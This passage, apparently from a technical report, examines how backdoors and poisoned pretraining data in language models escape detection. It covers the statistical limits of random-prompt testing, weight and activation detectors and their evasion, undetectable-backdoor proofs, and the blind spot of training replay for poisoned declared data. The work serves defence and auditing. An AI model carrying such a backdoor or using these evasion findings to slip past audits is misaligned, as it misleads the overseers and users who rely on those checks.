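The evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues' success rates at 0.1% poison rose with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) instead planted a preference for one of two named things and found that larger models kept less of it. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, but under 15% at 1.3 billion. The two kinds of poison may behave differently, since a general preference can affect ordinary answers, where post-training has more opportunity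 to correct it.

### What random prompts can rule out

Suppose an investigator compares a suspect model with an honest one. Honest reruns already differ in which harmful prompts they refuse, so the investigator has to define a relevant difference narrowly, for example as running a forbidden command. Let $p$ be the probability that a random prompt exposes such a difference. The chance that $n$ independent prompts expose none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

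$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If two models show no differences across 10,000 test prompts, the rate at which they differ is below about 0.03%. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could still give bad answers to as many as 300,000 of them.

A trigger that appears once in a billion prompts is far below this limit. The chance that 10,000 random prompts include it is about 1 in 100,000, and the investigator would need about 3 billion prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

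Even someone who knows the trigger can miss a weak backdoor. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent, whose training data included 2,500 poisoned documents, produced the malicious command in 0.07% of individual attempts when the trigger was present. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, once each, would have about a 50% chance of never seeing the command.

The 0.03% limit also holds only for prompts like those in the test, as Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger illustrates. Most customers would never use a path containing that company's name, so the agent would pass their tests. But such paths may be common on the company's own machines, and with 0.1% poison the 4-billion-parameter agents produced the malicious command in about half of individual attempts. A claim of behavioural equivalence therefore has to specify which inputs it covers, and it does not extend to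 inputs that an adversary chooses.

Testers can sometimes detect a backdoor by guessing phrases close to the trigger. The poisoned Llama model complied with about 7% of harmful requests that contained a similar phrase instead of the real trigger. But in the language-switching model, further training on clean text soon made such false activations rare, while the backdoor faded only slowly.

Choosing prompts more cleverly cannot solve the problem in general either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient procedure with only query access to the original and altered versions can find an input on which they differ.

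### Searching the weights and activations

An investigator who has the weights can search them for traces of a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the weights to measure how strongly fine-tuning changed a model's response to each token. The method compares these changes with those in several clean fine-tunes of the same base model, because fine-tunes tend to amplify some of the same tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

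Khilar then tried to defeat the method by adding a penalty to the attacker's training for the traces that the method looks for. The method failed on all eight models, every backdoor still worked, and normal accuracy was unchanged. A related detection test flagged none of six clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

The method also needs a trusted base model, which the investigator doesn't have if somebody may have poisoned pretraining. A clean rerun of pretraining would be a poor substitute, because its weights would be almost as far from the suspect model's as those of an unrelated run.

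Weight-based detection also seems to get harder as models grow. Khilar cites work on poisoned LoRA fine-tunes in which the detector's AUC fell from 1.00 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 for a 7-billion-parameter one. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored example above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community that began in 2020, came to a similar conclusion. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that weight analysis works best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones. The most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. Khilar describes a scanner of this kind that detected 36 of 41 backdoored language models with no false alarms. Reese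 and colleagues still consider large language models an unsolved problem, partly because these models accept so many possible inputs.

Activations, the values a network computes while processing an input, can provide other clues. A detector described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) clearly separated all eight backdoored models in its test from clean ones. One model's trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. The detector also reacted strongly to ordinary mentions of Harry Potter and to obsession with fictional series in general, though neither fully met the trigger's condition. An investigator may therefore be able to find the general subject of a meaning-based trigger first and then narrow it down.

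Other detectors try to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.987 to 0.992 for this task, even on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine activations. But rare triggers would still be hard to find. If a detector wrongly flagged one clean prompt in a thousand, reviewers would have to pick out a trigger that appeared once in a billion prompts from about a million false alarms.

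Khilar notes that Goldwasser and colleagues proved, for certain two-layer networks and under standard hardness assumptions, that an efficient auditor can't detect the backdoor even with full access to the weights. These theorems assume the attacker constructs the weights, so they may not apply to someone who can only plant documents. An attacker who edits the weights directly also departs from the recipe, so replaying the run from its declared seed could expose the edit even if nobody could find the backdoor by inspecting the model.

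Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues report that untampered models can develop similar weaknesses by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. To establish tampering, an investigator has to trace the trigger to poisoned documents, altered code or edited weights.

### Poison in the declared dataset

Donaghy and colleagues warn that probabilistic checks of training can miss a backdoor because a few documents are enough to plant one. Exactly replaying a random sample of the run is more likely to find such documents than this suggests, if they are undeclared and widely scattered. If 250 of them were placed at random in a run like Open-1B's, replaying ten of its 810 stretches would have about a 95% chance of covering at least one of the documents.

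Replaying a training run cannot reveal a backdoor if the poisoned documents belong to the declared dataset. Suppose an attacker posts 250 poisoned pages on the web and a developer unknowingly collects them, publishes the dataset's hash and trains deterministically. An auditor who repeats the whole run will get the same bits at every step, and so the same backdoor in the final weights. Nobody tampered with either run, because the attacker had corrupted the data before the developer declared the recipe.

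Xia and colleagues state that ReplayAudit does not cover this case. They included it as a control in their simulated audits, which detected it 0% of the time. This is the correct result for a system that checks whether training agrees with its records, but a client could easily mistake a passed audit for evidence that the model is safe.

A successful replay narrows the search for the cause of a backdoor. If the auditor has checked every step and trusts the code and libraries, the cause must be in the declared data. The published hash also prevents anyone from later removing the poisoned documents without detection.

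Poisoned documents are still hard to find. Souly and colleagues' largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would flag about 260,000 of them. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents would be poisoned. Hu and colleagues' more effective poison was also ordinary-looking prose, so a filter would have little to detect.

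If the investigator finds suspicious documents, the most direct test is to replace them with harmless text, train again and see whether the backdoor disappears. The new run can start from the last checkpoint before the first suspicious document. But when 250 documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through the run, so the investigator would have to repeat almost all of it. Repairing the finished model would take far less computing, but Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't yet be certain a repair has removed the whole backdoor.
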